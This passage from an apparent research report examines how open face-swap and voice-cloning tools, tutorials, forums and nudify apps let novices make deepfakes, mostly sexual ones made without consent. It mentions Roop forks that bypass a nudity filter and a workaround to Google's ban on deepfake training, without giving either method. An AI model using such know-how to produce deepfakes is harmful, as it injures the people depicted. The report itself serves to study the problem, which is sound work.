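Zao, a closed phone app from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Momo, also brought face swaps from a single photograph to the public. It put the user's face into a film scene within seconds. Fortune (2019) reported that Zao became the most downloaded free app in China about a week after its release, and that users needed only a smartphone and a Chinese phone number. Popular open programs that could swap a face from one photograph appeared four years later. Zao's users picked from scenes that the app supplied, such as clips from *Game of Thrones*, so they had no obvious way to put someone into pornography.

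Input's *Activists deplatformed a deepfake porn app, but others remain* describes a website that let anyone upload a photograph and have the face placed in an existing pornographic video. The site had an estimated 6.7 million visitors in the month before it went offline. Using it took about as much work as using Zao, and the harm came from the pornographic videos it supplied.

Marketing can have a similar effect. FaceMagic's listings in the Apple and Google app stores described it as a harmless way to see a friend or a boss dancing. But its advertisements on pornography sites promised to "make AI face porn in a sec", according to Vice's *A Popular Face Swap App Is Advertising Deepfakes on Porn Sites*.

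### Live video and single photographs

Perov showed DeepFaceLive to a deepfake forum in April 2021 and released it later that year. The news site Daily Dot reported that it let people appear with a different face during Skype or Zoom calls. His reasons are unclear. Daily Dot calls him secretive, and he declined to comment when Vice approached him the next year.

DeepFaceLive removed the wait between filming and seeing the result, but preparing a good likeness of a particular person was still slow. When Konstantin Simonchik of ID R&D, which sells detection software, tested his product against it, the realistic face took two days to train. Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*, which describes the test, also mentions that an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a deepfake of his boss told him to, but it does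 not identify the software they used.

Roop, released in 2023, did not require users to train a model, because it downloaded a face-swapping model that a company called InsightFace had already trained. A user chose one picture of a face and one video, then pressed start. Roop could run without a graphics card, though slowly. Its developer, who goes by s0md3v, called it a hobby project for learning about AI and said that better deepfake software already existed.

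Installing Roop was still a nuisance. So many people asked for help that the developer announced that such requests would be closed "without ceremony". The requests are decent evidence of demand among people who could find the program but not get it to work. Counts of finished videos leave these people out. The developer later stopped updating Roop for lack of time and interest, but said it still worked.

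Roop had a built-in check that refused nude images, but the project page of one fork advertises its version as "uncensored", with an easier interface and batch processing. The same page restricts the software to "technical and academic use". People could avoid Roop's check by switching to the fork, though this evidence doesn't establish what they made with it.

Deep-Live-Cam, by the developer hacksider, builds on Roop's code and uses a single photograph to swap faces in live webcam video. In August 2024 it was briefly the top trending project on GitHub. Biometric Update, drawing on Ars Technica, describes it as several existing packages under a new interface. Its swapping model comes from InsightFace. For users it was a considerable advance on DeepFaceLive, because they could change faces by choosing another picture and waiting up to half a minute.

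The project's page, *Deep Live Cam*, says the program is meant to help artists animate characters and model clothing. It asks users to get consent and label their output, and says that a check blocks nudity. It also suggests using the program to "surprise people on Omegle", a site for video chats with strangers, although labelling the output would make that difficult. The page warns that installation is not for beginners and offers them a ready-made version that is 60 days ahead of the public code.

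AIBars' *AI-powered real-time face swap and one-click video deepfake tool* listed Deep-Live-Cam at 72,500 stars in August 2025. A presumably later copy of hacksider's *Deep-Live-Cam* page shows about 81,000. That count puts Deep-Live-Cam well ahead of Faceswap and makes it the most popular open face-swap program described here going into 2026.

It nevertheless has the least documented misuse. The 2024 reports show people impersonating George Clooney and J.D. Vance to demonstrate the software, and attribute no fraud to it. There may have been little misuse, but for a live impersonation tool it seems likelier that misuse happened without the software being named. Makers of sexual deepfakes named DeepFaceLab because they were showing off to other hobbyists, whereas a fraudster has good reason not to name the software and the victim usually can't tell what was used.

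### Which step brought in new users

Across these histories, code became public, someone gave it an easy interface, and someone packaged it for one abusive purpose, though not always in that order.

| Technique | Public code | Easy interface | Product made for sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap trained on two people | Late 2017, the Reddit script | January 2018, FakeApp | None needed: users of FakeApp supplied the purpose |
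| Nudifying a photograph | 2019, copies of DeepNude after its launch | June 2019, DeepNude | June 2019, DeepNude |
| Face swap from one photograph | 2023 at the latest, Roop | 2019, Zao | The website that Input describes |
| Live face swap | 2021, DeepFaceLive | 2021, and easier from 2024 with Deep-Live-Cam | None on record |

The clearest expansion in the use of face-swap tools came when FakeApp's interface removed the need to handle code. Within weeks, the reported numbers went from thousands of forum visitors to a hundred thousand downloads, and the targets included private individuals as well as celebrities. The method was the same, and users still needed the pictures, a graphics card and hours of training. This suggests that the need to handle code had been keeping out most of the people who were willing to use the method.

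Tools packaged for abuse probably widened the group of users again, but the evidence for this is weaker. DeepNude's overloaded server and the face-swap site's 6.7 million visitors both suggest a much larger audience than any forum had. But many visitors may have come out of curiosity after reading the news, and Input describes the site's base of active users as small.

Published code matters even before it has a user interface, because other programmers can build on it. A Reddit user other than the script's author built FakeApp on the script within about three months, apparently with some collaboration between the two. Perov later built on Faceswap, and hacksider on Roop. Tse and colleagues describe this interaction between tiers of users, in which a developer who releases only code fails to account for the programmer who will write an interface for everyone else. Zao and DeepNude, by contrast,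 reached the public as finished products whose makers had kept the code private.

We cannot tell from the history alone how much of FakeApp's growth was due to the program itself. Motherboard published its story on the program in the same week that The Register counted 17,000 followers, and headlines announcing that anyone could now make fake pornography also served as advertising. There was no comparable community that had the script and the headlines but not the program, so nobody can separate the effect of the interface (Δp_g in the earlier formula) from the effect of publicity on willingness (Δw_g).

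The choice of cases adds a further bias. Journalists write about face-swap tools that spread and not about those that few people download, so a list of famous tools will make release look more consequential than it usually is. Uptake is also measured in followers for one tool and in downloads, monthly visitors or stars for others, so ranking FakeApp's 100,000 downloads against Deep-Live-Cam's 81,000 stars would be meaningless.

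### The developers' defence

Developers of open face-swap software mostly say that it helps researchers detect fakes, that it is useful for film-making and satire, and that they aren't responsible for what strangers do with it.

Releasing face-swap software does help researchers build detectors. Facebook and Microsoft launched a million-dollar competition to build deepfake detectors, and Petrov and colleagues report that its dataset includes fakes made with their methods. Vice found that 83 other papers had cited the DeepFaceLab paper by 2022. A detector developed without examples from the tools attackers use is of little use, as ID R&D's test against DeepFaceLive illustrates. But researchers mainly need the fakes. A developer could have given them a large set of finished videos, or shared the program only with laboratories that asked for it.

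Film-making is a better argument for open release in particular. Disney hired a hobbyist known as Shamook after his DeepFaceLab version of a scene from *The Mandalorian* went viral. A group called Deep Voodoo worked on a Kendrick Lamar video, and Chris Umé's imitations of Tom Cruise led to the company Metaphysic, which raised $7.5 million. According to Vice, the high-quality videos that led to commercial work came almost exclusively from DeepFaceLab. Their makers were individuals with home computers, who would probably never have had access to a studio's private tool. The benefit may not last, though, since Metaphysic's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had moved mostly to proprietary software.

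Face-swap software has legitimate uses, but they appear to be a small share of the total. DeepFaceLab's developers claimed on its page that more than 95% of deepfake videos were made with the program, a figure Vice could not verify. A 2019 paper co-written by Henry Ajder, later Metaphysic's head of policy, found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. If both figures held at the same time, at least 91% of all deepfake videos were both pornographic and made with DeepFaceLab (95 + 96 − 100), which is about 96% of the program's output. This is only a rough indication, because the figures are from different years and the first is promotional. Still, developers who claim that their program dominates the field can't reasonably treat the pornography made with it as someone else's responsibility.

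"How people use that tool is not our responsibility," Nikolay Chervoniy, one of DeepFaceLab's developers, told Vice. The project's conduct weakens that claim. Its page sent newcomers for the main guide to a forum run by MrDeepFakes, then the largest site for sexual deepfakes, and Vice saw chats in which Chervoniy helped users who were plainly making them. He replied that the forum had the most complete guide, built up over years, and that he saw no sense in throwing it away. Vice concludes that nobody can support DeepFaceLab without actively supporting non-consensual pornography. That is too strong for an effects artist who downloads the program and never visits the forum, but it fairly describes how the project itself operated.

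Faceswap's developers behaved better, condemning the misuse and banning it from their project, but Ding and Suresh observed that nothing in the software enforced the ban. The difference between the two projects' attitudes may not matter much to someone whose face ends up in a video.

The remaining defence is that the software was coming anyway. FakeApp's author said it was "impossible to stop anyone from doing what they want with this tool", and Metaphysic's chief executive said of open-source software that once the cat is out of the bag, it's out. This argument is about marginal uplift, so it gets stronger with each release. By 2024, anyone whom Deep-Live-Cam's maker turned away could have used Roop or one of its forks for recorded video, or DeepFaceLive for calls if they were willing to wait. The argument was weakest when FakeApp's author used it, because in January 2018 someone who couldn't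 program had no comparable free alternative.

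## Experiments with novice users

Unlike FakeApp's history, an experiment can separate the effect of a program from the effect of publicity. Few people have run such an experiment with deepfakes. When Mehta and colleagues published theirs in 2023, they knew of no other study of whether novices could make deepfakes.

### Two hours to fake Kevin

Participants had two hours to produce a video of Kevin, a member of the research team, saying "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". They received three videos of Kevin talking, each about an hour long, and a six-second clip of someone else saying the sentence. In the first session they could use any tool they could find. In the second, the researchers gave them two open programs, one for cloning the voice and one for matching Kevin's lips to the new audio, with a short tutorial for each. Both programs ran on Google's cloud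 computers, so nobody needed a good graphics card.

All the participants were university students. "Novice" here means someone with no expertise in making deepfakes. Of the 39 people in the first session, 11 had taken a course in machine learning, and the others had studied some computing or visual effects. Three had made deepfakes before as jokes, using phone apps. Anyone stuck for more than ten minutes could ask the staff for help, and they suggested a next step but didn't fix the code. Participants earned $35 or $45 per session, plus $10 for a complete fake.

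| Result | Own choice of tools (39 people) | Named tools and tutorials (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video with fake voice | 9 (23.1%) | 17 (58.6%) |
| Fake video only | 6 (15.4%) | 0 |
| Fake voice only | 4 (10.3%) | 9 (31.0%) |
| Neither | 20 (51.3%) | 3 (10.3%) |

The success rate rose by 35.5 percentage points, to about two and a half times its level in the first session. But ten fewer people completed the second session, and those who had struggled in the first may have been more likely to stay away. Counting all ten as failures lowers the second rate to 17 of 39, or 43.6%, and the gain to 20.5 points, while counting them as successes raises the rate to 69.2%. The sample is also small, and treating the sessions as separate groups gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of roughly 13 to 58 points. A better calculation would compare each student's results across the two sessions,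 but the paper gives only totals.

The students improved mostly at faking voices. The number who produced a fake voice rose from 13 of 39 to 26 of 29, while the number who produced a fake video rose only from 15 to 17. If the ten missing students count as failures, the tutorials raised the success rate for video by about five percentage points. The video program in the second session was a lip-sync tool, which redraws only the mouth in genuine footage, so the experiment provides little evidence on how much a tutorial helps someone make a face swap.

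The same people also did the task twice, so some of the gain must come from practice. A control group repeating the task without tutorials would have shown how much.

Open tools were available in both sessions, so the gain is an estimate of what guidance adds once the tools are public. It doesn't measure the effect of releasing them, though the students' choices in the first session are some evidence of that effect. At least 11 of the 13 who made a fake voice used open software. For video, seven of 15 used open software, six used apps or a web tool, and two used ordinary editing software.

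### Finding a tool or getting it to work

The help requests recorded by Mehta and colleagues suggest that debugging was a bigger obstacle than finding the right tool, the reverse of the order they conclude. Of 28 requests in the first session, 14 concerned debugging and only four concerned finding a tool. In the second session, when nobody had to look for a tool, ten of the 15 requests were about debugging. That is about one debugging request for every three people in each session, so the tutorials hardly changed how often students got stuck. The students also reported spending only about a fifth of their time on finding tools, editing files and other odd jobs combined.

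The conclusion may still be partly right. A student who has picked an unsuitable program may not realise it, and will ask about the error message instead of asking for a better program. Mehta and colleagues say that some students never identified the right tools. But the second session changed the tools, the instructions and the hardware at once, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the jump in success. Staff help, similar to what real users get from forums, probably raised the success rate in both sessions.

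### Whether the fakes were any good

Five examiners in their twenties reviewed the results, knowing that the videos might be fake. With the sound off, only two videos from the first session passed as real. About two-thirds of the voices sounded human but not like Kevin, and the rest sounded only vaguely like him. In the second session, all the examiners agreed that the silent videos looked realistic and that the voices sounded vaguely like Kevin, though the lips were slightly out of time on close inspection. With picture and sound together, they judged every finished video from both sessions to be fake.

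This unanimous verdict is weaker than it looks, because the man in the video told the examiners it was a deepfake. They were also checking for flaws, which someone scrolling through a feed or answering a worried phone call may not do. The verdict matters mainly for fraud and political deception, since a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake.

The two-hour limit also held the students back, and many of them said they could have finished with more time. In *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, Eberl, Kühn and Wolbring (2022) gave the older method much longer. These social scientists, who had no special knowledge of computing, filmed two people under matching conditions and left DeepFaceLab training for three weeks. Eighteen students then watched the face-swapped lecture and did not notice anything wrong, though they had no reason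 to look for flaws because their task was to rate the teaching.

### Later attempts

In most later tests, one person made the deepfakes. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with easily available online tools, then tested them on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the student had no special training or equipment. The fabricated scandals left false memories in 6% of people who read them as text, 14% of those given an audio or video deepfake, and 25% of those given a deepfake made with a paid service. Across the whole study, though, Murphy and colleagues found that deepfakes weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

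Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a similar test in 2025. A researcher with no experience of image manipulation produced a live face swap in 70 minutes, using a graphics card bought in 2020 and a single picture of each invented face. The researcher relied only on an AI search engine for guidance. Getting the result into video-call software took the longest, and a similar problem delayed Mehta's students.

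Two of the obstacles in the 2023 experiment have since shrunk a great deal. Tools that work from a single image have removed the need for hours of footage, and an AI assistant can suggest which program to use. But a researcher at a security company is not a typical novice, and the company sells protection against this threat. One success also shows only that somebody can do it, while estimating p_g, the share of a group who can, requires counting failures too.

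(Some demonstrations don't test novices at all. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, visitors saw themselves turned into celebrities by DeepFaceLive, but Axios' *Deepfakes are easy to make, but also easy to detect* (2024) explains that a team working with a professional security consultant ran the program for them.)

Voice cloning has become easier still. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) found that four of six hosted services lacked basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports' testers easily cloned voices from public recordings on four services, and that four made custom clones for free. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that the law students who prepared it cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure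 on a commercial service that accepts clips of five to sixty seconds, and had cloned voices read known scam scripts.

These tests count services rather than people, but a novice can hardly fail at a task that only requires supplying a clip and typing a sentence. In 2023 the students spent about a quarter of their time on the voice. Where a hosted service is this easy to use and checks so little, a new open voice model can't add many people who can make a crude clone. The best results still take skill. King says that a high-effort voice deepfake requires enough expertise to modify or build a model, and perhaps a few thousand dollars of computing.

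### What listeners notice

The clearest flaw in the 2023 fakes was that the cloned voices sounded little like the real speakers, and this problem has largely gone. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) reports an experiment in which listeners took a commercial clone for the real speaker's voice about 80% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that when these listeners were asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

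The largest study is *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which compares 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game with results from the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fake speech fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech but have become more suspicious of speech in general.

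Between 2021 and 2026, players became more suspicious of speech recordings and worse at telling real ones from fakes. In 2021 they labelled 72.9% of fakes and 27.3% of real clips as fake, a gap of 45.6 points. By 2026 the figures were 71.2% and 35.9%, a gap of 35.3 points. Greater suspicion alone should have led players to catch more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. Some of the decline may come from the choice of clips, since the later game covered 138 speech systems instead of 13 and both games favoured clips that fooled people most often.

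Detection rates varied with the type of system. Players caught 75.4% of fakes from the older family of models, which includes the voice cloner in Mehta's second session. They caught 65.9% from systems built on language models, which Müller and Choong say dominate open-source speech, and 61.3% from commercial services. Fakes from the dominant open approach were thus 4.6 percentage points easier to detect than commercial ones.

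Scam calls may be harder to judge than neutral speech. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and listeners' average accuracy was below chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems can imitate. Training doesn't seem to help much. In a large experiment described in the August 2026 survey, hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved performance only slightly.

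### What viewers notice

People still detect video fakes more often, at least when they are looking for them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 viewers judged whether the speaker in each clip was really the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and 73.3% of the time on fakes. That group is small, but a much larger experiment had a similar result. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* tested 2,215 people on 44 political speeches and found that they were significantly better than guessing, though far from perfect, and that many raised suspicions before anyone asked.

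Homemade fakes get similar results. Hedrih reports that 76% to 78% of the people in Murphy's study identified the fabricated stories as fake once the researchers asked, but 33% also called a true story fake. The Unit 42 researcher's live face swap broke up during quick head movements or when a hand passed in front of the face, and the lips lagged slightly behind the speech.

An employer who isn't expecting a deepfake may miss the signs of one. HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* describes how Jake Moore, a security adviser at ESET, used $50 of software to disguise his face and voice as those of an invented woman. The persona got through three rounds of interviews, and two companies hired her. Moore has 22 years of experience in crime prevention and research, so his success isn't evidence of what novices can do, but it does suggest that people detect deepfakes less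 often in ordinary life than in laboratory tests.

### The missing comparison

No experiment here randomly assigned people to open or hosted tools, so none measures what open release adds to a novice's ability. The simplest trial would give a harmless task like Mehta's to two groups of ordinary adults with a range of computer skills. One group could use any tool, and the other any tool except open ones. Judges who didn't know which clips were fake would score the results, and the difference in success between the groups would estimate Δp_g for each level of skill. This would be an underestimate if the second group used hosted services built on open models. Further groups, with and without a tutorial, could separate the effect of the program from that of the guidance.

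Such a trial would need far more people than the 39 Mehta and colleagues had. Suppose the true success rates were 12% without open tools and 20% with them, as in the invented example used earlier for a hosted baseline. Researchers would need about 330 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more to compare levels of skill.

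## Forum studies: how communities teach newcomers

People who get stuck using face-swap software at home can ask a forum for help, much as students in Mehta's experiment could ask the staff. Forums have offered this help for about as long as the software has been public. Researchers have closely studied r/deepfakes, the Reddit forum where face swapping started; MrDeepFakes, which opened eight days after Reddit removed r/deepfakes and has since closed; and a long-running thread on the anonymous message board 4chan. Their work shows clearly what help was offered and who asked for it. It provides much weaker evidence of how many people would have managed without help, because those who read a guide without posting, or gave up, can't be counted from the posts.

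### Mostly technical questions

Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, sorted the threads of the two early forums by subject. They had 1,256 archived threads from r/deepfakes, from December 2017 to February 2018, and about 5,200 from MrDeepFakes, up to August 2021. Technical help made up 49.2% of threads on r/deepfakes and 42% on MrDeepFakes, where it also drew 60% of the replies. Requests for fakes came to 17.6% and 14.2%. (The r/deepfakes share for technical help may be too high. The archive lacks threads that users or moderators deleted early, and people have more reason to delete a pornographic video than a question about an error message.)

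So although MrDeepFakes existed to show pornography, people used its forum mostly to get and give help. On the forum, 92.7% of posters wrote ten posts or fewer, and 77.8% kept to one subject. These figures are consistent with people leaving once they had solved a problem, but equally consistent with people giving up.

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, returned to the site in late 2023 and found 3,256 threads in its question sections. Of these, 80.6% got a reply, with a median wait of 3.4 hours, and accounts less than 45 days old had started 39.3% of them. Stack Overflow, the main help site for programmers, answers about the same share of its questions. But when Timmerman and colleagues searched there for DeepFaceLab, they found 15 questions, only six of which had answers. A novice with a DeepFaceLab problem had few other places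 to go. (A reply isn't a solution, of course, and neither team checked whether the advice worked.)

YouTube tutorials could lead newcomers to the MrDeepFakes forum. Timmerman and colleagues examined 30 tutorials and found that 17 linked to the project pages of DeepFaceLab or DeepFaceLive. DeepFaceLab's page linked to MrDeepFakes eight times. Someone who only wanted to learn visual effects could therefore end up on the forum, and some did. One member told a user who wanted to talk about film scenes, "You are on a porn site dude." Timmerman and colleagues worry that this route introduced novices to a market almost entirely for sexual deepfakes. If they are right, the forum made some people more willing, as well as more able, to make such deepfakes, but they didn't follow individual newcomers to see whether any of them changed their minds.

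### Faces, software and computing power

Han and colleagues read 25 guides and tutorial threads and found that would-be makers had the same trouble getting enough pictures of the target, running the software, and paying for a good enough graphics card. Members helped each other with all three problems, but more with some than others.

MrDeepFakes users recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures per person for the shared-encoder method. Members collected, cleaned and posted these sets of pictures, which they called facesets. Timmerman and colleagues counted facesets for 455 people, of whom 69% were women and half were American. About 78% worked in entertainment or sport. The other 22% were politicians, executives, journalists or religious figures. Their faces could be useful for disinformation, but threads about them got fewer views.

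Han and colleagues later found 711 threads sharing facesets, only two of which asked for money. But of the 326 threads requesting a new set, only 8% received a link to any files. Members gave away what they had already made but seldom did new work for strangers. Someone who wanted to fake a film star could therefore skip the most tedious step, collecting thousands of pictures, while someone who wanted to fake a classmate had to do it alone. Sharing mostly made celebrities easier to target, and the need for so many pictures gave other people some protection. Programs that work from one photograph have removed that protection.

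One person's work on software helped the whole community. The main DeepFaceLab guide had two million views. Members preferred DeepFaceLab to Faceswap partly because Faceswap's developers refused any involvement with sexual content. That refusal influenced which program people used, if not whether they used one. Members also linked to 141 code projects on GitHub, 60 of which came with academic papers, some published that same year. Nine of the projects were forks of Roop, and seven of those bypassed its nudity filter.

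Many members got their computing power from graphics cards on Google's Colab service. Google banned deepfake training there in May 2022, and members soon posted a workaround that required no programming. Users later disagreed about whether it still worked. Han and colleagues think such bans deter some people by making deepfakes harder to make, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

### Asking someone else to make it

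Many visitors did not want to learn how to make fakes and asked others to make them. Timmerman and colleagues found 742 threads on MrDeepFakes that requested a fake, and 98.5% of them were in the sexual sections. Paid requests rose from about seven a month on r/deepfakes to 70 in August 2021.

The site then grew quickly. By November 2023 it held 42,986 videos with over 1.5 billion views, and Han and colleagues counted 830 paid requests and 411 free ones. Paid requests got replies more often than free ones (94.7% against 72.9%) and sooner, typically within 16 hours rather than after five days. Only 1,880 of about 611,000 users with public profiles had ever uploaded a video, so most members had come to watch, even allowing for people who made fakes and kept them private.

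Selling was even more concentrated. About 228 users answered requests for videos, and one of them answered 531 requests. Han and colleagues found only 58 posts with a price, because most haggling happened in private messages, so the average of $87.50 is only a rough guide. Quotes ranged from $1 for a one-minute video to $1,500 for a film scene that a moderator thought AI couldn't manage. Buyers would pay more for videos with several people, difficult camera angles or a male target, since facesets of men were scarcer. Moderators, some of whom sold videos themselves, warned buyers against offers under $50.

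Han and colleagues also coded a random sample of 263 paid requests by motive. Buyers wrote openly of sexual pleasure in 23.7% of them, and a few wanted to humiliate the woman. Another 7% presented the video as a favour to the community, and ten buyers described the fakes as art. Han and colleagues regard the view of fakes as art as new to the study of online abuse. It may help explain why people taught strangers for free, since hobbyists who see their work as a craft often want to pass it on.

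The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined by follower counts such as 100,000 on Instagram. Han and colleagues checked the 1,942 people who appeared most often, 95.3% of them women, and found that 271 fell far short of the threshold. They found no online presence for 29. Two uploaders had put 38 Guatemalan newscasters into more than 300 videos. One buyer asked for a fake of someone he described as his partner, supplied a few photographs, and reported a week later that he was delighted. People could therefore commission fakes of private individuals well before the free facesets were useful for making them.

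Requests for free images on 4chan seem almost never to have succeeded. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, identified 17,702 requests for generated images there between June and November 2025. Of these, 41.6% got a reply, but only 62 (0.4%) got a reply containing an image or a resource for making one. Other requests, such as those for tools and guides, succeeded more often, about 10% of the time (921 of 8,821).

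The 0.4% figure for fulfilled requests is probably too low. Images accompany 42% of all posts in these threads, so it would be strange if almost none of them answered a request. Images sent privately, or posted without a link to the request, wouldn't be counted. The paper also reports three successes out of 100 to 200 requests in most months, which is inconsistent with a total of 17,702. Still, even a tenfold error would leave 96% of requesters with nothing. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that this pushes people to learn the skill or pay for an app. That is plausible, but they couldn't follow the disappointed requesters to check.

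### From onlooker to maker

Medeiros and colleagues give the most detailed account of teaching. They collected 282,154 comments from 813 successive instances of one 4chan thread, which users restart whenever it fills up. They read the text and never viewed the images. Two researchers labelled 400 posts by purpose, allowing several labels per post, and the team then trained a program to label the rest.

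| Role | What the post does | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Socializer | Chats, praises or reposts | 241,653 |
| "Genner" | Shares generated images or answers requests for them | 80,856 |
| Veteran | Comes from a named user, or one who plainly knows the community's history | 22,568 |
| Requester | Asks for images, tools or advice | 9,780 |
| Educator | Shares tools or guides, or answers questions about them | 3,659 |

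The labels are usable but rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions such as requesting or sharing. The two sets of labels are also inconsistent, with 17,702 requests for images under the action labels but only 9,780 posts by requesters of any kind under the role labels.

Educators wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but that figure understates their reach because each new thread linked to the same guides. These included instructions for training an adapter and links to 156 finished adapters depicting 141 female celebrities. When one user asked how to make sexual images of people he knew, another told him to follow the guide using their pictures instead of a celebrity's, and said he had done this for every girl he knew.

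Requests targeting private individuals may be far more common than the text of posts suggests. Medeiros and colleagues flagged only 0.45% of posts as targeting private individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which studied the sexual deepfakes themselves on 4chan, found that 55.78% of the people targeted were not celebrities. The first figure counts posts and the second counts targets, but people who post a picture of an acquaintance have little reason to explain who she is.

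Medeiros and colleagues could track changes in role only for the 391 users who had usernames. Of these, 172 posted generated images at some point, and 71 of the 172 had first appeared in another role, usually chatting. Of those 71, 40 (56.3%) had interacted with an educator before posting their first image. One user asked for a guide to training an adapter, received it, said thanks, and later posted a first image.

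Medeiros and colleagues conclude that educators act as bridges and suggest disrupting them. They may be right, but the finding that 56.3% of makers had dealt with an educator can't show it without a comparison group. The paper doesn't report how many of the 219 named users who never posted an image had also dealt with an educator, so the published figures fit either no visible association or a very strong one. If 123 of them had, which is the same 56%, then about 24% of users became makers whether or not they had dealt with an educator. If only 44 had, the rates would be 48% for users who had dealt with an educator and 15% for those who hadn't.

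Even the strong association could arise without any effect of teaching. Someone who has already decided to make these images will look for a guide, so the decision may explain both the contact and the first image. Heavy posters are also more likely to encounter an educator and to post an image because they post more. A user's first image under a name may not be the first he made, since he may have posted others anonymously or before the study began.

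Anonymity is the larger problem. More than 95% of the posts are unsigned, so the finding rests on the few people who chose to be recognisable. They may be keener than the rest or want a reputation. The 56.3% could be too high or too low. Medeiros and colleagues say it may be a lower bound because people who were already makers in June don't count as having changed, but that only makes the count of 71 too low.

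Researchers may be able to run a better test with the same material by comparing named users who asked similar questions, some of whom got an answer and some of whom didn't. Only 55% of requests for tools or guides drew any reply, and whether a request gets one must depend partly on luck, such as who is online at the time. Both groups would have wanted to learn, which removes much of the self-selection, but the result would be imprecise with so few named users.

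### Refusing to help

Some developers have tried to limit misuse by withholding support. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people who develop, moderate or use an open deepfake program, which the study does not name. The program's leaders say publicly that it is for ethical uses only. They ban anyone who discusses sexual material in the project's chat server, and they refuse to help people make sexual deepfakes. One of them said, "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you."

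The project's leaders saw little else they could do. The program's licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. They had discussed adding a nudity filter or a watermark, but expected someone to remove it and users to move to the altered version, where nobody enforced any rules. The history of Roop's forks suggests this was realistic. Several interviewees added that closing the project would achieve nothing, since rival programs would remain.

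Widder and colleagues are sceptical of some of this helplessness. They point out that a leader who lamented the licence had helped to choose it, and that a filter can signal a community's disapproval even if an expert can remove it. But the idea that software must be free for every use is deeply held. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) notes that the Free Software Foundation opposes even licence terms that forbid using software for torture, because it considers them unenforceable.

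The restraint also had limits in practice. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, and chose to overlook these uses because the reports helped him improve the program. Interviewees disagreed about whether the program should be easy to use. One contributor guessed that the developers kept it difficult on purpose, to weed out people with bad intentions and little technical knowledge. But a leader said his whole motive was to make the technology as accessible as possible.

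Han and colleagues think the experience of MrDeepFakes shows that denying support is not a viable way to prevent abuse. Refusal clearly couldn't stop a determined person when four in five questions were answered on another forum. It may have stopped others, but nobody has counted how many people gave up after one project turned them away. The interviews can't show this either, because the participants responded to a message that the project's leaders had helped write, and they probably didn't include people who had been refused help.

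Outside pressure seems to have made the leaders stricter. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader said the public statements were a response to both actions.

### Learning, commissioning or using an app

Technical discussion was rarer on Reddit than on 4chan, and newcomers to Reddit often found advertisements. Medeiros and colleagues examined 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI images, over the same months. The model that 4chan users mentioned most came up 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit. The researchers identified 54 nudify apps by name, and 3,683 Reddit submissions mentioned at least one.

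Two-thirds of those submissions carried a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits when someone signs up or pays. One post about an undressing bot attracted more than 380 replies with such links, some of them probably from automated accounts. In October 2025 the most-mentioned app changed its terms to let it end its rewards and cancel users' credits, and mentions of it fell sharply. The timing suggests that many of the people recommending it mainly wanted the credits.

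A person without skills therefore has a choice between learning from a forum, commissioning a maker and using an app.

| | Learning from a forum | Commissioning a maker | Using a nudify app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often free, apart from the computer | $87.50 on average, from a few public quotes | Credits, which users buy or earn by recruiting others |
| Pictures needed | About 20 for an adapter; thousands for a good trained face swap | A few photographs, in one reported case | One photograph |
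| Skill needed | Installing programs, training a model and fixing errors | Finding a competent seller | Almost none |
| Further images | Free and without limit | Another fee | More credits |
| Who can refuse | Nobody, once the program is installed | The seller | The operator |

An app is the obvious choice for someone who wants one picture of one person, because it needs only a photograph and a few credits and doesn't require them to work through error messages. Schools have reported pupils using nudify apps to make sexual images of classmates, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Forum teaching probably leads far fewer people to make such images than the apps do, although no study has counted both.

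The forum attracts people who want more control, or more images than they are willing to pay for. On 4chan, three-quarters of requests for resources were for tools to generate images independently. There, 89.7% of reactions to shared adapters were favourable, while 30% of reactions to links for commercial apps were hostile. People who learn this way can produce images indefinitely with no operator to stop them. They can also give away the adapters they train, so the next newcomer only needs to learn how to load a file.

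## Counts of models, services and their users

Most of the tools that forum members share come from model repositories, which keep a public record of uploads and downloads. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected 1,451 sexual models and adapters that 4chan users shared in early 2026, and nearly all of them first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. Nudify services publish no such record, so estimates of their size are much rougher.

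### Adapters of real people

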